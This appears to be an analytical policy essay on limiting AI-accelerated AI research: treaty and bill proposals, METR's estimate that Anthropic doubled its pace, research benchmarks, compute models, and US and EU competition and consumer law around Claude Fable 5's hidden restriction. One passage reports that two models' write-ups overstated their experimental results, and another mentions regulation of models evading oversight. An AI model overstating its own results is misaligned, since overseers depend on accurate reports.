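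One of the agreements Lifland mentions is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, bring large groups of AI chips under international monitoring, and restrict research into more capable or efficient AI. The research restriction is necessary because better methods let a developer build the same model with less computing power, so a limit on computing power alone weakens every year. It is also the most intrusive rule, since inspectors would have to monitor what researchers study as well as what they build.

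### Reporting rules and bills

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see them. The law does not limit how much research AI may do.

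It may also miss some important models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

In June, OpenAI asked for a US federal framework that would support monitoring of progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), OpenAI wanted the law to require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models. That would give the government information without setting how fast the research could go.

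Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, proposed weaker rules than its chief executive's later essay. The Next Web reported that the draft would have let evaluators work without a licence and required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

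Six weeks later, Amodei wanted evaluators to be part of the government or licensed by it, and the government to be able to stop internal training and use as well as commercial releases. On state laws, he argued that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei's essay is an early, non-binding outline, so the text that Anthropic's lobbyists next take to Congress will be better evidence of what the company supports.

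### Whether a limit could be enforced

An internal limit is harder to check than an external one, because customers notice when a model refuses them but can't see what a company's own staff do with it. A developer could also evade Amodei's waiting period by making many small improvements, because the period applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland assumes in his estimates that the rule would cover every improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

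The main safeguard proposed is embedded evaluators, who could read training records, see which model staff had used and ask why. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a government statement that Amodei cites, recommended similar steps across the industry. But evaluators depend on a company's goodwill if it admits them voluntarily, and METR's experience suggests that they may learn a lot they cannot publish. A legal right of access, with the power to report to a regulator, would make a company's promise to limit AI-driven research much easier to believe.

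### Competitors and China

Anthropic makes its strictest recommendations conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same because it worries about careful developers slowing down alone. Joint limits would address that worry, though antitrust law may restrict what companies can agree to without government support. They would also suit the companies already ahead, since a limit that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the existing order. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

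Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, including the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which Amodei supports. Lifland thinks this would gain too little time. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he considers a deal with China necessary. Both positions depend on how hard alignment is, which nobody has yet established.

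### Lost safety research

Limits on AI-driven research could also slow safety research, since the same models help with both. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas today's models offer plenty to study. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

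His waiting period would also allow safety work, because it forbids only the use of a new model to improve capabilities. In practice, safety and capabilities work often overlap. An engineer who uses a new model to repair a faulty reinforcement learning environment removes a possible cause of misalignment, and may also make the next model better at its tasks. A developer under commercial pressure would have a strong incentive to call that repair safety research, and an evaluator would have to decide whether to accept that description.

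## Which restrictions would slow AI progress, and which would only widen the lead?

A restriction slows AI progress if the world's most capable model improves later than it otherwise would. It widens the lead if other developers fall further behind the leading company. A limit that applies only to users outside the company imposing it can widen the lead without slowing progress, because that company keeps using its own model for research. The size of both effects depends on how much AI speeds up research today and on whether something else, such as computing power, holds research back.

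### Measurements from inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside the company for eleven weeks. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use.

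METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

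METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

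The assessment covers tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how well the result carries over to other work. Anthropic's redactions removed the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on both. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The assessment studied only one company, so it does not measure how fast the companies behind Anthropic are progressing.

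*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was just below two, close to the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of its leading indicators.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't directly measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if Claude leads many experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered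 to run.

### What the models do well and badly

Some outside tests examine particular research skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. The model describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip. 24 human experts also worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

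Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results has improved at the same rate since 2023, so the sudden change is in how quickly models reach a good result.

The tasks suit AI because each has a clear, quick score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure how large the drop is. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything.

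In *TasteVal*, someone else has already chosen the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the work that human researchers in four fields went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers pursued. Adding agents helped at first, but groups up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human standard. But the comparison rewards agreement with people, so an agent with a better idea than the whole field would score badly.

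*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention. Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars of chip time on experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated these results. But Epoch compared the models with one discovery that had already succeeded, and most human research projects would fail that comparison too. The models also worked alone, so the test does not measure how much faster a human inventor works with their help.

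*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test, in which agents had to improve working systems on 45 AI research tasks. Agents were scored on how much of the gap between the starting system and a perfect result they closed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect result may be impossible on some tasks, in which case these percentages would understate the agents' performance.

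This is all consistent with METR's estimate. A researcher who knows what to try can work much faster with an assistant that writes the code and runs the experiments efficiently, even if the assistant has no original ideas.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

If AI produces ideas and code faster than a company can test them, computing power for experiments becomes the constraint.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better methods and more training compute both raise a model's capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so Cotra looks to better methods, which would have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Finding those methods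 takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

pace of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing power)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

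Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the idea that experimental computing power stayed the same. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which the pace of progress equals labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. When AI makes researchers twice as productive, a company has good reason to also double the computing power they can use. Doubling both doubles the pace, while doubling the pace with fixed computing power would take about 3.5 times the labour.

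On this account, 55% of the credit belongs to AI labour and 45% to computing power. Applying that split to METR's 80% reduces the share due to AI itself to 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli also cites an Anthropic researcher who felt limited by ideas and computing power but no longer by code.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that extra computing power always costs the same, since Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost of each additional unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing power, AI's share could be the full 80%. It could also be that high if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

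Without Claude, Anthropic's progress could have slowed by more than AI's 44% share of the credit suggests. Anthropic may have moved more chips to experiments because Claude gave its researchers more ideas worth testing. If so, many of those chips would have gone to something else without Claude.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding computing power for experiments. The Decoder reported that in June, Anthropic thought chip or energy shortages were unlikely to stall the trend, because it had seen no flattening so far. The redacted evidence on bottlenecks would help decide between these explanations.

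If Tadepalli is right, a cap on the computing power used for research would slow the leader even if its staff kept their best model. It is harder to predict how losing AI help would affect followers. A company with few chips cannot test many ideas however good its AI engineers are, so it may lose little when the help stops. But better experiments also save chip time, which matters most to a company that cannot buy more chips. On *TasteVal*'s tasks, a human expert would need 2.3 times as much chip time to get as far as Opus 5.5 did.

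### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. One *research-month* is the progress a developer would make in a month without AI help. The leader starts six research-months ahead, and AI help makes it 2 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times for the follower. Without any restriction, after 12 months the leader has added 24 research-months and reached 30, while the follower has reached 19.2. The lead has grown from 6 research-months to 10.8.

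| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2 | 1.6 | 30 | 19.2 | 10.8 |
| External limit | 2 | 1.2 | 30 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Internal limit | 1.5 | 1.6 | 24 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Both limits | 1.5 | 1.2 | 24 | 14.4 | 9.6 |

The external limit widens the lead to 15.6 and leaves the frontier at 30. The internal limit narrows the lead to 4.8 and lowers the frontier to 24, so the leader would need 16 months to reach 30 instead of 12.

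More generally, if *a* is the leader's speed, *b* the follower's and *t* the number of months, the frontier is the larger of 6 + *at* and *bt*. An external limit reduces only *b*, so it cannot slow the frontier unless the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader.

The external limit in the table is probably harsher than the one on Fable. By Tadepalli's formula, with computing power fixed, a speed of 1.6 requires researchers to be 2.35 times as productive as without AI, and a speed of 1.2 requires 1.39 times. To slow the follower from 1.6 to 1.2, the limit would therefore have to cut its researchers' productivity by about 40%. If it cut productivity by only 10%, the follower would still work at about 1.5, and the lead would reach 12 instead of 15.6.

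A smaller loss is plausible because Anthropic passes flagged requests to Opus 5. When Jaffe and Sherburn made that model think for longer between experiments, they could not statistically distinguish its results from those of Opus 5.5, although Opus 5 cost 42% more to run this way. Their margins of error were wide, so there may still be a real difference. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested research agents without internet access and found large differences between models in choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. A follower that had to use a much weaker model could therefore lose a lot.

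A follower with a comparable model of its own would keep working at 1.6, whatever Anthropic withheld. OpenAI is in this position. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development.

### Howard's proposal

Under Howard's proposal, the leader doesn't use its best model, but everyone else keeps access to it. The effect depends on what the leader uses instead. If an older model still lets it work at 1.5, the proposal has the same effect as the internal limit in the table, with the frontier at 24 and a lead of 4.8.

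If the leader gave up all AI help, it would work at human speed and reach only 18 research-months. The follower would draw level after ten months and finish the year at 19.2, leaving the frontier 10.8 research-months behind where it would have been with no restriction. But once the follower had the better model, Howard's rule would apply to it instead. If each company worked at human speed while ahead and at its usual speed while behind, they would stay nearly level from then on and finish the year just under 19.

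In this example, the proposal therefore slows the frontier and narrows the lead, while the Fable restriction does neither. Howard would probably welcome only the narrower lead, since he opposes slowing self-improvement but fears one company having it alone. He could reply that the example has only one follower, whereas in reality many developers with access to the best model might together make up for the progress the leader gave up.

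The proposal would also change what developers choose to build and sell. A company that could not use its best model for research would have less reason to train it. It might also keep the model secret, and then outsiders would neither get access nor know that the company was supposed not to use it for research. And if the next company behind is less careful, as Anthropic fears, narrowing the lead would put that company in front sooner.

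### Close rivals and shared discoveries

A six-month lead overstates the gap between the top companies. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Six months better describes the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity, which Epoch put at six to seven months.

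Suppose instead that the leader starts only one research-month ahead and its rival also works at speed 2. With no restriction, they reach 25 and 24 research-months. If only the leader accepts an internal limit of 1.5, it reaches 19 and trails its rival by five, but the frontier falls by just one, to the rival's 24. If both accept the limit, they reach 19 and 18, and the frontier falls by six. When competition is close, limiting one company therefore does much less to slow progress, and that company has a reason to insist that others join.

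An external limit could slow the frontier when competition is close. If help from the leader's model let the rival work at 2.2, the rival would reach 26.4 and pass the leader's 25. Withholding that help could bring the frontier back down to 25, but no lower. This case may be rare, because a company strong enough to overtake the leader probably has a good model of its own.

Discoveries also spread through published papers, departing employees and distillation. In the original example, suppose the follower gets a quarter of the leader's new progress on top of its own. With no restriction, the follower reaches 25.2 and the lead is 4.8. An external limit doubles the lead to 9.6. An internal limit now slows both companies, because it leaves the follower less to copy. The leader reaches 24 and the follower 23.7.

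Ideas can also flow from the follower to the leader. If the leader could use a tenth of the follower's discoveries, it would lose about half a research-month under an external limit. That is a small loss over a year, but it could grow if the limit affected many universities and open-model developers whose work everybody uses.

### Racing pressure

The example assumes that companies work at the same speed however far ahead or behind they are, but real companies would react. A follower that loses access to Claude might invest in its own tools and recover from 1.2 to 1.4, which would reduce the lead from 15.6 to 13.2. The leader could also drop an internal limit if it became nervous about its shrinking lead. If it did so after six months, it would reach 27 by the end of the year, which would undo half of the slowdown.

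A company with a longer lead might slow down, but it could just as well spend its extra profits on more chips and move faster. The example cannot show which is more likely, because that depends on the company's managers and investors.

Research speeds may also rise as models get better at research. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, but METR's evidence is too uncertain to make this a firm forecast. If progress does compound, an early internal limit would also slow the leader's later research, because the leader would have a weaker model to do it with. An external limit would hold the follower back more each month, so the lead would grow faster than in the table.

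### Spending the lead on safety

The best argument for a longer lead is that it gives the leader more time to pause and work on safety. With no restriction, the leader ends the year 10.8 research-months ahead of a follower that advances 1.6 research-months per month, so it could pause for 6.75 months before the follower caught up. After a year of the external limit, the lead is 15.6 research-months and the follower advances 1.2 per month, so the leader could pause for 13 months.

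The leader could instead use the time gradually, by limiting its own research as well as its help to rivals. With both limits, the frontier falls to 24 but the lead is still 9.6, close to the 10.8 with no restriction. Withholding help from rivals makes up for most of the lead lost by slowing internal research. A company that feared being overtaken could therefore defend withholding that help as the condition for slowing its own research.

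An external limit could have some safety value even if the leader never slows down. In the example, the follower reaches 30 in 25 months instead of 18.75. If a badly protected model becomes dangerous at 30, the public has about six more months to prepare for the follower's version. The leader's version still arrives after 12 months, so the delay helps only if the follower is the main danger or if people learn something useful from the leader's model in the meantime.

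The argument for a pause depends on the leader giving up progress. If the leader keeps working at speed 2, it reaches 54 research-months after two years, and only the follower has slowed down. Anthropic's six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period show some willingness to give up time, but both are much shorter than the 13 months in the example.

A record of how the leader divides its computing power between capabilities and safety would help outsiders judge whether it was using its lead this way. METR had planned to check this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

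## What do competition law and consumer law allow?

Competition law governs whether a developer may refuse to help rivals with AI research, and whether several developers may agree on a limit. Consumer law governs whether a developer may charge for a service and secretly make it worse. No court appears to have ruled on a restriction like the one on Fable 5, so any answer has to draw on older cases about ski lifts, telephone lines, newspapers and phones.

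### Refusing a rival in the United States

US law generally lets a company choose its customers, and it may turn away a competitor for purely selfish reasons. The main exception is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal antitrust law, which forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best-known case in which a refusal broke this law. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company then stopped offering the joint ticket and refused to sell Highlands its own lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and annoyed skiers for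 no apparent reason except to hurt its rival.

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such claims much harder to win. Federal law required Verizon to let competitors use its local telephone network, and a competitor's customer complained that Verizon was handling their orders badly to drive customers away. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation. Unlike the ski company, Verizon had not ended a voluntary arrangement, because it had never shared its network by choice. The justices also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices. They described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

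The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, combined these ideas in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Under that ruling, a monopolist breaks the law by refusing a rival only if it meets three conditions:

1. It ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement.
2. Its only conceivable purpose was to give up profit now in order to earn more later by excluding competition.
3. It already sells the product to similar customers.

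A rival suing Anthropic would first struggle to prove that Anthropic has a monopoly. Courts in that region generally look for a market share of at least 65% and barriers that keep competitors out. Fable 5 was the most capable model on public sale in June, but OpenAI had roughly caught up by November. The rival could define the market more narrowly, as help with building frontier models, and point out that OpenAI and Google also forbid this use. That would show a shortage of willing sellers, but US courts have been reluctant to treat several independent companies as sharing a monopoly.

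The evidence from past dealing is mixed. Anthropic can argue that it never agreed to sell this help, because its terms already banned competing use. But older Claude models gave the help to people who asked. Anthropic also sells Fable to the general public, whereas Verizon did not sell ordinary customers the network access its competitors wanted.

A rival would find the condition about purpose hardest to meet. Four months before Fable 5, Anthropic had published its worry about speeding up other developers, so safety is at least a conceivable purpose. In an American court, a company without a monopoly usually needs no justification for refusing a rival, and a monopolist may need only a believable one. Safety may therefore matter less there than in the public debate.

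Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off Windsurf looks more like *Aspen*, since it ended sales Anthropic had been making willingly. But Anthropic had no obvious monopoly then either, and it could cite its shortage of computing capacity.

Secrecy would weaken a monopolist's legal position. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had broken Section 2 partly by deceiving programmers, who thought its Java tools produced software for any operating system when the programs could run properly only on Windows. A dominant developer whose model secretly gave rival engineers poor help could face a similar charge.

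Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed an antitrust claim that Microsoft had forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The dispute was about exclusive supply, so developers can learn little from it about refusing to help rivals.

### Refusing a rival in Europe

EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Courts normally presume dominance at a market share of about 50%. That is lower than the American benchmark, but probably still more than Anthropic has.

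The traditional test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of *Der Standard*, a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery network, which belonged to a much larger competitor. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, it has no *objective justification* (a legitimate reason apart from weakening competition), and the service is indispensable to that company. The network was not indispensable because *Der Standard* could reach readers by post and through shops.

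A claim for Fable's help would probably fail this test as well, because a rival developer can hire engineers, run an open-weight model, or use the answer from Opus 5. These substitutes may be slower or worse, but *Bronner* does not entitle a competitor to the best available version of a service.

A judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, made it easier for some companies to challenge a refusal of access to a platform. The energy company Enel had asked Google to make its JuicePass app, which finds and reserves charging stations, work with the system. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform. The platform's owner must have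 built it for other companies to use as well as itself, and access must make the app more attractive.

Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes that Enel had remained successful without access, which would have been a serious problem under *Bronner*. Another law firm, VBB (2025), adds that an authority need only show the refusal was capable of harming competition.

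A rival developer could argue that Claude's API is this kind of platform, because Anthropic sells it for other companies to build products with. The argument fits a company like Windsurf, whose coding tool ran on Claude much as JuicePass would have run on Android Auto. It is less convincing for a company that wants Claude's help to build a replacement for Claude. The judgment concerned an app's access to a platform, and no court has extended it to helping a competitor build a rival platform.

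If Anthropic were dominant, it would probably need a stronger safety justification in Europe than in the United States. The Court accepted that, where no template yet existed for a type of app, Google could refuse access that would endanger the security or integrity of its own platform. Otherwise Google had to develop a template within a reasonable time, possibly for a fee. Anthropic's worry is instead about what another company might build elsewhere.

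*Hilti* (1991) is an unhelpful precedent for Anthropic. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, made it harder for customers to use other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. The EU's lower court ruled that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous when laws and public authorities exist for that purpose. A court could rule the same way against Anthropic, because the EU's AI Act already imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic could reply that no authority yet controls how fast a careless developer outside Europe builds such a model.

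Anthropic would also have to explain why its system card gives a safety reason for the restriction while its developer documentation gives a commercial one. Google also gave Enel more than one reason, first saying that only media and messaging apps were compatible with Android Auto and later citing security and the cost of creating a template. Both of Anthropic's reasons may be real, but a court would want to know which one explains how broad the restriction is.

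### Weakening a paid service in secret

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law in the United States, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

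Anthropic's original limit on Fable 5 fits much of this definition. Because users got a notice when Fable's other filters took effect, they could reasonably have assumed that an answer without a notice was the best the model could give. The difference also mattered to businesses, which faced what Ready called a "supply chain risk". Anthropic could respond that the limit affected very few customers and that it had published the policy.

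Apple's slowing of older iPhones is a useful comparison. In January 2017 Apple issued a software update that reduced the peak speed of some iPhones that had worn batteries and had been shutting down without warning. Apple did not clearly tell owners, and it confirmed the slowdown only in December, after users had compared speed tests. By then, some owners may have bought a new phone when a new battery would have been enough.

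Apple apologised and made replacement batteries cheaper. Italy's consumer authority still fined it €10 million in 2018, partly for failing to give owners proper information about their batteries, and France fined it €25 million in 2020 for not telling owners that updates could slow their phones. In the United States, Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to iPhone owners and $113 million to a group of states, without admitting wrongdoing.

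Apple had a genuine technical reason for slowing the phones, but that did not excuse hiding the slowdown from owners. By the same reasoning, a developer could weaken its model's answers for sincere safety reasons and still break consumer law by hiding the change. The cases differ, however, in that Apple slowed phones people already owned, while Fable 5 had its limit from the first day. Apple's update also affected millions of people, and Anthropic corrected its policy within two days.

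Anthropic disclosed its policy, but on page 13 of a 319-page system card. The FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising advises companies to put an important qualification close to the claim it qualifies rather than leave it in their terms of use. Specialists found the passage quickly, and The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) named the research firm SemiAnalysis among the critics. A developer that reads system cards closely would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had misled it, but most people buying a Claude subscription would never open a system card.

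A case about Anthropic's advertising suggests that a disclosure placed far from the claim it qualifies may not be enough. In *Kahn v. Anthropic*, two subscribers challenged the promise that Claude Max plans gave "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. The promise was true for each five-hour session, but separate weekly limits reduced the benefit. By the plaintiffs' calculations, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage of one model and the $200 plan gave six times.

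Anthropic argued that its website explained the limits. On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed important parts of the case to continue, noting that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). The test in the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) is similar to the FTC's. It is whether a significant portion of the public, or of the targeted customers, could reasonably be misled.

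The decision came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Their case is also simpler in one respect, because they can point to a specific number in an advertisement. Someone suing over Fable would have to show that Anthropic had promised the model's full ability or had a duty to mention the limit.

The order also suggests that the engineers most likely to have triggered that limit could have trouble suing under consumer law. The judge dismissed Kahn's claim under a California consumer law because he had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes, but allowed him to amend it. An engineer building a model for an employer could face the same objection and might have to rely on the employer's contract. Private customers cannot sue under the FTC Act.

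EU law has a similar gap, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not protect companies that buy API access. Those companies would have to rely on their contracts or on narrower rules about misleading advertising to businesses. The directive forbids a business to omit or hide information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission would probably change that decision. Providing the information unclearly or too late can also break the rule, so a passage deep in a technical document would be a weak defence against a consumer's complaint.

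The system card alone was probably not enough disclosure for ordinary subscribers. A prominent notice on the sales page would have solved only part of the problem, because customers still could not have told which answers to distrust. The notices that Anthropic added in June address this, so the current restriction is much easier to defend under consumer law.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on 30 September that the FTC had opened an investigation earlier in the year and expected to demand information within weeks. The investigation concerns potential harm to consumers, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Walker (2026) linked its timing to scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The FTC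 has not announced a case about Fable 5's hidden limit.

### Agreeing on a restriction with rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies can break it without having a monopoly. Courts condemn the most harmful agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without a detailed study of their effects. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A developer could therefore break the law by agreeing with its competitors to slow down, even if it may lawfully slow down alone.

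Four subscribers made this accusation on 18 September 2026 in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages (three times their loss) and a court order against the conduct, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

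According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US law generally protects such requests as political activity.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely on public statements instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the approving replies from the heads of the other companies as acceptance. According to Stan, they also use two later statements. On 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

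The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements add up to an agreement to slow down, since support for the same idea is not enough. On 12 September, Altman clearly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported, but evaluators do not necessarily slow anything. The subscribers must also prove that they lost something, which may be hard because OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling stronger models by November. Lehane's remark may be their best lead, because it points to private discussions that a court could order the companies to disclose. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

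An agreement between AI companies could still break competition law even if its motive were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would have the same problem if they argued that competition makes them move too fast. They would have a stronger case if they defended a specific safety standard and showed that it restricts competition no more than necessary.

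In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement. A pact to make AI safer would have a better purpose, but regulators could also treat it as an agreement to limit technical development.

Anthropic imposed the Fable restriction alone, and neither the lawsuit nor Amodei's essay is about it. If the leading developers agreed to withhold research help from everyone else, lawyers would call it a *group boycott*. Such an agreement could be even legally riskier than a joint slowdown, because the companies would bear none of the burden. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar competing-use clauses, but this does not prove a boycott, since companies may copy one another's terms without an agreement.

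### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Amodei anticipated some of these problems in his September essay. Huamani reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Both could be right, because companies can already share some safety research lawfully, while an agreement on how fast to develop new models is much riskier legally.

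The plaintiffs in *Buist* present Amodei's request for legal permission as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. But a careful company would also ask for permission. If courts treated asking as proof of guilt, companies would have less reason to ask.

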